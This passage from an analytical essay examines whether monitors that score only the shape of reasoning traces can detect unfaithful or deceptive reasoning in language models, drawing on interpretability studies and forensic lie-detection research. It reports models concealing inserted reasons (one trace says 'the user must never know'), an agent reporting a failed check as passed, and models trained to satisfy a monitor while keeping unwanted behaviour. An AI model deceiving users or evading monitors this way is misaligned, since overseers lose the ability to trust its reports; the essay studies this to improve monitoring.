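| Common misconceptions | 42.7 | 40.5 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| Algebra | 37.4 | 36.1 | 67.8 | 72.8 |
| Biomedicine | 43.8 | 52.4 | 79.2 | 79.7 |

CIE-Scorer easily beat the simple baselines, but it did not clearly beat a judge that reads the reasoning trace. Shen and colleagues left this judge out of their comparison, so its scores here come from *FaithCoT-Bench*. The judge did far better than CIE-Scorer on logic and slightly worse on the other subjects. The slight differences could easily be chance, because each subject has at most 100 questions and the margin of error for an accuracy of 78% is therefore at least eight percentage points either way.

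Shen and colleagues list an accuracy of 71.6% for a baseline test that adds mistakes to the algebra traces and checks whether the answer changes. *FaithCoT-Bench* gives 81.6% for the same test, which would put it above CIE-Scorer's 77%, so the baseline also needs checking.

A bigger problem is that the labels also come from reading the traces. Two experts looked for signs such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals and one-sided discussion of the possible answers. They agreed well after discussion, but they had no record of the model's computation. When asked what "coma" originally stood for, one model explained that the word comes from the Greek for "deep sleep" and concluded that it did not stand for anything. The experts labeled this trace unfaithful because it supposedly overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, but it looks more like an ordinary inference that the word isn't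 an acronym.

Shen and colleagues also trained CIE-Scorer on these labels to give small distances to traces labeled faithful and large ones to the rest. The distance is therefore partly learned from the experts' judgments. The circuits do seem to help, since F1 fell by 2.5 to 21 points when the researchers removed the network that encodes them. But some of the system's success may come from the meaning of the sentences, because hidden states contain information about it.

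The two parts of the distance also correlated with different problems. Post-hoc reasoning, where the trace justifies an answer the model had already reached, had a correlation of 0.58 with the content part and only 0.22 with the structure part. For traces whose steps had no real connection to the question or answer, the correlations were 0.24 with content and 0.61 with structure. If this pattern holds with better labels, a monitor that used only structure would have the most trouble detecting post-hoc reasoning.

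In a small individual project, angkul intervened on sentences in 218 traces from one 7-billion-parameter model to measure the links between them. On average, each sentence affected the next more strongly in faithful traces (0.68) than in unfaithful ones (0.40). This result is preliminary and the scores varied widely, so it doesn't show that a sparse graph can identify an unfaithful trace.

### When the model settles on an answer

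A simpler approach is to compare when a model settles on its answer with when the answer appears in the trace. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems.

They estimated internal commitment with the logit lens. A model normally converts only its final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to hidden states from earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model would write if it stopped there. After each step, the researchers recorded the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. A program checked whether the answer had appeared in the text by that point. The two measures match at a step if the model has both committed to the answer and written it, or has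 done neither.

In the eight-step trace about two numbers that add up to 17, the answer first appears in step 6. If the model had committed to it at step 3, the measures would match at steps 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8, or 62.5% of the steps.

The match rate averaged 61.9% across all the models and problems, but it depended heavily on the task. Qwen2.5-32B matched on only 4.4% of steps in a planning task, while a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model matched on 91.6% in a test of academic knowledge. A mismatch doesn't always mean the model committed to an answer early, since the answer sometimes appeared in the text before the lens detected it.

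Li and colleagues then used five detectors to sort the mismatches. Of 168,302 detections, 58.0% were "confabulated steps", which they interpret as steps the model writes after it has committed to an answer. In one planning problem, a DeepSeek model assigned the answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step but wrote more than 30 further steps.

The 58.0% figure is less clear than this example because the detector flags any mismatched step where the probability changes by less than 0.02, without checking whether the model has committed to an answer. If the answer is already in the text but the lens never detects it, the later steps can also count as confabulated. The researchers estimate that about 85% of these detections came from traces where the model did not commit to an answer at least two steps before writing it. One step can also trigger several detectors, so the detections overlap.

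Other tests give better evidence that the model often doesn't need these steps. Replacing steps that only the confabulation detector had flagged changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighboring steps lowered accuracy more. Cutting a trace at a flagged step led to the right answer 7.8 percentage points more often than cutting it at a random step. However, if flagged steps tend to come later, those cuts would also leave more of the reasoning in place.

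Li and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures the timing of an answer rather than everything the model believes. It can miss an answer that is spread across several tokens or stored in a form the logit lens can't decode. In one math problem, the model wrote an inequality that showed the minimum was 16, but the lens gave the answer a probability of zero until the next step, where the model wrote "the minimum value is 16". The lens detected that the model was ready to state the answer but missed that it had already derived it.

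The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that settled early on a wrong answer and spent the rest of the trace defending it could look uncommitted throughout. It is especially important for a monitor to detect this case.

Reasoning that continues after the model has committed to an answer is also not necessarily unfaithful, since post-hoc reasoning can be sincere and the model may be checking its answer. The trace is misleading if it presents the model as undecided when the answer is already settled.

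Training can change which mismatches are common. Among the 32-billion-parameter models, confabulated steps made up 57.6% of detections for the ordinary Qwen model and 37.4% for the DeepSeek version trained to reason. Strong conflicts between the internal answer and the written trace made up 7.1% for the Qwen model and 28.9% for the DeepSeek version.

### Why a content-blind monitor can't do the same

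CIE-Scorer and the commitment study both compare a trace with something outside it, whereas a content-blind monitor has only the trace. If the model in the eight-step example had committed at step 6 instead of step 3, the match would have risen from 62.5% to 100% with no change to the trace's text. TRACT and the text-based graphs would therefore give both versions the same scores.

The text might still contain indirect signs of what happened inside the model. For example, if models tend to stop making corrections once they have committed, a monitor could look for traces where the corrections end early. Li and colleagues asked three language models to judge traces, and the judges disagreed with the internal detectors about which kind of mismatch was most common. But the judges gave one label to each trace while the detectors labeled individual steps, so the disagreement is little evidence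 about whether such signs exist.

Developers could test this more directly by generating many traces for the same question, using internal measurements to label when the model committed to an answer in each, and checking whether shape alone predicts early commitment. A monitor that passed this test on new tasks and models could run without access to hidden states. Until one passes, success with circuits is not evidence that a program can find the same information by counting steps.

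Outsiders also can't use the internal methods on a closed model, because they can't record its hidden states. Developers who can record them may find that the methods need too much memory and computation. When Shen and colleagues tried Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, it ran out of memory on two of the four subjects, even with an 8-billion-parameter model and a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. CIE-Scorer roughly halved the peak memory use, but it still has to trace circuits for every sentence it checks.

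## What the forensic record implies for monitors that ignore content

Someone with only the text of a trace is in much the same position as an assessor with a witness statement, so the forensic record could show what to expect from a monitor that scores a trace's shape. Some forensic findings apply to traces better than others, though, because witnesses describe events they remember and models mostly don't.

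### A trace is not a memory

The Undeutsch hypothesis predicts that people describe events they lived through differently from events they invented. True accounts are supposed to be less orderly because one memory brings up another. That explanation doesn't apply when a model works out 17 × 6 in its trace, because the model is calculating rather than remembering an event. Writing the trace is part of doing the work, so the trace is closer to a page of rough calculations than to a witness statement.

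An agent's trace is more like testimony when it describes something the agent did earlier, such as running a test. But the test's output is usually on record, so a monitor could compare the description with the output instead of looking for signs of a real memory.

Reality monitoring treats evidence of thinking as a sign that an account is invented. This sign is no use for reasoning traces, which consist of thinking, and it also works poorly for people. Gancedo, Fariña and colleagues (2021), in *Reality Monitoring*, pooled 33 comparisons covering 3,052 accounts. Invented accounts contained more signs of thinking, but the effect size was only −0.11, and it varied so much between settings that the effect would reverse in about 43% of them.

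| Accounts compared | Effect size for signs of thinking (positive = more in true accounts) |
|---|---|
| All accounts | −0.11 |
| Adults | −0.28 |
| Children aged 9–16 | 0.22 |
| Children aged 3–8 | 0.63 |
| Events the speakers had experienced | −0.03 |
| Events the speakers had watched on video | −0.20 |
| Raters counted signs of thinking | −0.20 |
| Raters judged them on a scale | 0.42 |

The effect was not significantly different from zero for events that people had experienced themselves. The direction of the effect also depended on whether raters counted signs of thinking or judged them on a scale. Studies using the two methods may have differed in other ways, but a program that counts words such as "because" may not measure the same thing as a human assessor.

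Adding more criteria doesn't necessarily help. A combined score on four criteria (sights, sounds, places and times) had an effect size of 0.80, compared with 0.46 for a combined score on eight. Only two comparisons used the shorter list, but Gancedo and colleagues think some of the extra criteria may add noise.

### Sincere but wrong

An unfaithful trace may resemble a sincere false memory more than a lie. Blandón-Gitlin, Pezdek and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria-based Content Analysis of True and Suggested Accounts of Events*, compared false memories with lies directly. They had 76 students perform a series of odd tasks, such as sticking pins in a small scarecrow. A week later, each student described three tasks:

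- one they had performed,
- one they had not performed, though the interviewer claimed to have seen them do it on video,
- one they had not performed and now had to pretend they had.

The researchers judged that 51 of the students had at least a partial memory of the suggested task. On CBCA, which has a maximum score of 32, these students' true accounts averaged 11.39, their deliberate fabrications 10.62 and their suggested accounts 9.58. The suggested accounts, which were sincere mistakes, therefore looked less credible than the lies. Practice may explain part of this, because everyone told the lie last. The interviewer also pressed students who couldn't remember the suggested task, which may have produced hesitant accounts.

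The order was different for length, with suggested accounts averaging 428 words, true ones 405 and fabricated ones 363. A monitor that flagged short accounts would have had some success in detecting the lies but none in detecting the false memories.

CBCA did worse with the 19 students who had a full memory of the suggested task. Their total scores for true, suggested and fabricated accounts did not differ significantly. In another experiment, 21 adults had a full false memory of putting slime in a teacher's desk as children. Their accounts of this false memory averaged 12.81 and their accounts of a real event at school averaged 13.62, also not a significant difference.

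The next table shows the structural criteria for people with full false memories. Each criterion has a maximum score of 2.

| Criterion | School event: true | School event: suggested | Recent task: true | Recent task: suggested | Recent task: fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical structure | 1.55 | 1.48 | 1.55 | 0.89 | 1.66 |
| Unstructured production | 1.26 | 1.21 | 1.50 | 0.95 | 1.45 |
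| Quantity of details | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.47 | 1.18 | 1.37 |
| Spontaneous corrections | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

For the recent tasks, logical structure and unstructured production separated false memories from true ones but barely separated lies from the truth. For the school events, neither criterion separated false memories from true ones. A result for one kind of false account may therefore not hold for another, so a monitor tested on deceptive traces may do poorly on unfaithful ones. The groups are too small to establish that structure is better at finding sincere mistakes than lies.

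*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) offers a closer comparison because it studied people's reasons instead of their memories of an event. The experimenters asked 80 participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and explain why. In some trials, they secretly swapped the photos, so participants had to explain a choice they had not made. Participants noticed only about 28% of the swaps. In the other swapped trials, they gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected.

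The researchers compared 163 of these explanations with 228 explanations of real choices. They found no significant difference in length, pauses or hedges such as "I think". Two of the 47 comparisons they tabulated for these explanations were significant, about as many as chance would produce. When people spoke for up to a minute, their explanations of real choices contained slightly more nouns and positive adjectives. Neither difference appeared in explanations from an earlier experiment.

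These explanations were short, averaging 20 words in one condition and 97 in the other, so a long trace might contain more clues. People may also have been guessing at the reasons for their real choices. If so, both groups contained rationalizations, and the experiment had no clean sample of faithful explanations, a difficulty researchers also have with models.

### Training compared with coaching

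Less than ten minutes of coaching raised liars' CBCA scores. Training gives a model far more practice, and the model can pick up the form of good reasoning from its training examples without anyone intending it.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) show this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* with small models they trained to solve artificial math problems. One problem describes the animals in a salt marsh and the organs in each animal, and asks how many organs the marsh contains. It also includes a fact about walruses that the answer doesn't need. A program has a record of which quantities each answer depends on, so it can check every step of a trace.

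Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on such problems calculate only the quantities they need, and took this as evidence of planning. But the traces in the training data had also left out everything unnecessary. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces that calculated every quantity. On problems with 15 operations, the original model left out everything unnecessary in 99.9% of its traces, while the new model did so in only 40%. Even that 40% is not evidence of planning, because 38% of the problems contained nothing unnecessary to leave out.

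The researchers then asked the original model about a different quantity in the same problem. It sometimes still calculated the quantities needed for the old question. This was uncommon, but on problems with many irrelevant facts, the share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. A trace without wasted steps could therefore mean that the model had planned its solution, or only that it had learned a habit that suited the question.

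In another test, they trained a model on traces taken from unrelated problems with the same number of operations. It answered 81% of problems of familiar length correctly, although every trace it wrote concerned the wrong problem. A model trained to answer without a trace got 88%. The irrelevant traces apparently contributed nothing, but still looked like mathematical working. If we replaced all the names with nonsense words, a monitor could not detect that the steps belonged to another problem.

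Puduppully and colleagues also checked the traces of the model they had trained only on correct, efficient solutions to problems with up to 15 operations. On harder problems, more of its correct answers came with invalid traces.

| Operations needed | Correct answers (out of 4,096 problems) | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces with no error visible in the trace alone |
|---|---|---|---|
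| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% | 78% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% | 51% |

The last column covers traces that had correct format and arithmetic and defined every symbol before using it. The program found their errors only by comparing the trace with the problem, and the error was usually a step that used the wrong quantity. Most of the other invalid traces on the hardest problems had a broken format. A structural monitor could catch those, but it would miss about half of the invalid traces on the problems where invalid traces were most common.

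These models are tiny by current standards, and an invalid trace isn't necessarily unfaithful. The researchers did not test whether the traces reflected the models' internal computation. But their results do show that a model can learn to produce traces with an efficient, coherent shape without the reasoning that people usually infer from it.

Training can change a model's honest traces as well as its deceptive ones, whereas coaching a liar changes only the liar's account. If developers train a model against a monitor, the model can learn to satisfy the monitor while keeping the behavior they wanted to prevent.

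### What a reader can catch

The content of a reasoning trace can reveal deception that barely changes the trace's shape. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models almost always included Einstein. The researchers then inserted a passage into the trace in which the model appeared to decide to leave him out because it hated humans. Across 50 such questions, the expected name appeared in over 99% of the original lists but only 8–26% of those written after the insertion.

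When the researchers asked why the name was missing, one model disclosed the inserted reason in only 1.0% of cases, another in 5.1% and a third in 17.9%. When the inserted reason was milder, such as Einstein's popularity with pseudoscientists, the rates rose to between 14% and 71%. Hao and colleagues counted an answer as disclosure only if the model gave the reason and accepted it as its own, so these figures exclude some partial admissions.

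They also printed two traces that a DeepSeek model wrote before answering the question about Einstein. In one, the model mentioned its resentment of humanity, chose a respectable excuse and wrote that "the user must never know." Any reader would recognize the deception. In the other, the model called its list "intentionally provocative" and planned to present it as one perspective on scientific achievement. It never wrote that it was hiding anything, so someone who saw only this trace might accept the explanation as sincere.

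A reader with the whole conversation would still find the hateful passage in the earlier trace. Outside an experiment, though, the real reason may never appear in the text, so even a careful reader could miss the rationalization.

Shape would not have helped a monitor much with either trace. In both, the model considered how the user might react, picked arguments for the omission and adjusted its tone, as an honest model might when preparing a tactful answer. The plainest evidence of deception was a sentence that a monitor would have to understand. However, two traces can't show that honest and deceptive reasoning never differ in shape in such cases, and the instructions in these conversations may have encouraged the model to conceal its reason by telling it that the user couldn't see its trace.

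### False alarms when deception is rare

A monitor's error rates have very different consequences when deception is rare. Suppose a company checks 10,000 traces, of which 100 are deceptive, and a structural monitor separates deceptive from honest traces with a generous effect size of 1.03, the figure for whole lists of forensic criteria.

| False-alarm rate | Deceptive traces flagged | Honest traces flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
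|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 of 100 | 2,970 of 9,900 | 2.3% |
| 1% | about 10 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | about 9% |

At the 30% setting, a flag raises the chance that a trace is deceptive from 1% to 2.3%. Most flags are still wrong at the stricter setting, which would catch only about three deceptive traces if the effect size were 0.5, close to the average for summed forensic scores.

The same monitor could look good in a laboratory. If half the traces in a test were deceptive, 70% of its flags would be correct at the 30% setting. A developer who reported only this figure would badly mislead customers about how the monitor would work on ordinary traffic.

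Suppose the company wants to catch 70 of the 100 deceptive traces and have at least half of its flags be correct. The monitor could then raise at most 70 false alarms among the 9,900 honest traces, a rate of about 0.7%. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, that would require an effect size of about 3.0. Only unusual forensic results come near that, such as the 2.71 from field studies whose ground truth may have been circular.

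### What a monitor should have to pass

The hardest requirement to meet is ground truth that doesn't depend on the trace. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a problem similar to the circular ground truth in some forensic field studies. A trace in which the model states a plan to deceive is good evidence of deception. But if researchers use only such plans as labels, they will label as honest every deception that the model doesn't write down. A detector could score well on the test and still be useless against those deceptions.

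Labels can also depend on how the traces are judged. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that one automated judge rated 69.7% of a set of traces faithful, while another method rated 82.6% faithful. The gap was 43 percentage points for hints that tested whether a model would go along with the user's opinion. A monitor could therefore appear to improve or get worse just because the researchers changed judges.

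A false statement isn't enough to establish deception either. In one test that Smith and colleagues examine, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and expression, as if it were writing fiction. The researchers doubt that it was trying to fool anyone. A monitor trained on examples like this might learn to recognize role-play rather than deception.

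*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses a stricter rule, counting a contradiction between a model's reasoning and its answer as deception only if other evidence suggests that the model misled someone deliberately. In the paper's example, the model reasons that a required check failed and that it should hide this, then answers that the check succeeded. The rule avoids treating every change of mind as a lie, but the evidence of intent in this example still comes from the trace.

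Smith and colleagues suggest testing how a model behaves in closely related situations. Suppose an agent reports a failed test as passed when it has reason to think nobody will check, but reports the failure accurately when it expects an inspection. This pattern would be evidence of strategic deception even if the agent never wrote down a plan. Establishing the pattern would take many runs, and a model might respond to the word "inspection" out of habit, but labeling the behavior as deceptive wouldn't depend on how the trace looks.

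Developers should also fix the monitor's features, weights and cut-off before they see the test data, to reduce the risk of the overfitting that made some forensic formulas look so accurate. Gancedo and colleagues conclude that reality monitoring isn't ready for use in court, partly because it has no strict cut-off that would keep an invented account from passing as real. A monitor also needs a cut-off, and its hit rate and false-alarm rate need to be measured.

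Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many honest traces. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 300 of them, its true rate could still be about 1%, because a monitor with that rate would raise none on 300 honest traces about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

The test data should come from models and tasks that the developers did not use to build the monitor. Structural signs of wrong answers worked well for some models and failed for others, and there is no reason to expect signs of deception to be more stable. The test may also need to change for each model. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a model could deceive a dangerous user by giving a wrong answer. Google's Gemma 3 often gave the wrong answer but then told the user that it was trying to disrupt their plans, so it would have been a mistake to label every wrong answer as deception.

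Honest and deceptive traces should also match in length and come from equally difficult tasks. If all the deceptive traces come from hard tasks, the monitor may only be detecting hard tasks, just as some forensic tests may have measured how familiar people were with childbirth or a military exercise. Paired traces like those of Merrill and Srivastava would avoid much of this problem. Developers should report how well word count alone detects deception, so that readers can see whether a monitor's other features improve on it.

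Finally, the test should include models that have learned the form the monitor treats as honest. The coaching experiments compared informed liars with uninformed ones, and researchers could similarly compare models trained on different styles of reasoning. If the monitor's scores follow the style of the training data more closely than the ground truth, developers shouldn't use it to judge honesty. No published structural monitor seems to have met all these requirements.

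### Where shape could still help

A structural monitor is most useful as a cheap first filter. Suppose the company in the earlier illustration has a second model that reads traces, catches 80% of the deceptive ones it sees and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Reading all 10,000 traces would catch 80 of the 100 deceptive ones. If the company can't afford that, it could run the structural monitor at its 30% setting and have the second model read only the 3,040 flagged traces. The second model would then catch about 56 deceptive ones.

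Without the filter, the company would catch only about 24 deceptive traces by reading 3,040 at random, so the filter more than doubles the number caught for the same amount of reading. The improvement is smaller with the more realistic effect size of 0.5. The company would then have to read 4,020 filtered traces to catch 48 deceptive ones, while reading the same number at random would catch 32.

These figures are based on the assumptions that the reader does equally well on traces the filter selects and traces it passes, and that deceptive traces still look different from honest ones. If a model's deceptive traces came to look more honest than its honest ones, the filter would pass the traces that most needed reading, and random selection would do better. The company should therefore also read a random sample of the traces that the filter passes. Since deception is rare, a small sample won't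 reveal much. Of the 6,960 traces that pass in the first example, 30 are deceptive, so a sample of 500 would contain about two.

Shape could also be one input among several. For two independent signals of different strengths, the earlier formula for combining cues becomes:

combined d = √(d₁² + d₂²)

Suppose a monitor that reads the trace has an effect size of 2.0. Adding a structural score with an effect size of 0.5 raises the total to 2.06. With false alarms at 1%, the hit rate would rise from about 37% to 40%. That gain might be worthwhile, since the structural score takes almost no compute, but it would probably be smaller in practice because a model that reads a trace also has access to its length and order.

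Structural scores may be more useful for comparing large groups of traces than for judging single ones. Suppose an update changes a model's average score on the same set of tasks by 0.2 standard deviations. A change that small would be nearly useless for deciding whether any one trace is deceptive. But with 1,000 traces from each version, chance would typically move the difference between the averages by only about √(2/1,000), or 0.045 standard deviations, so the change would be easy to detect. It could mean that the model had become less honest, more efficient or just more talkative, so the developers would have reason to read some of the new traces.
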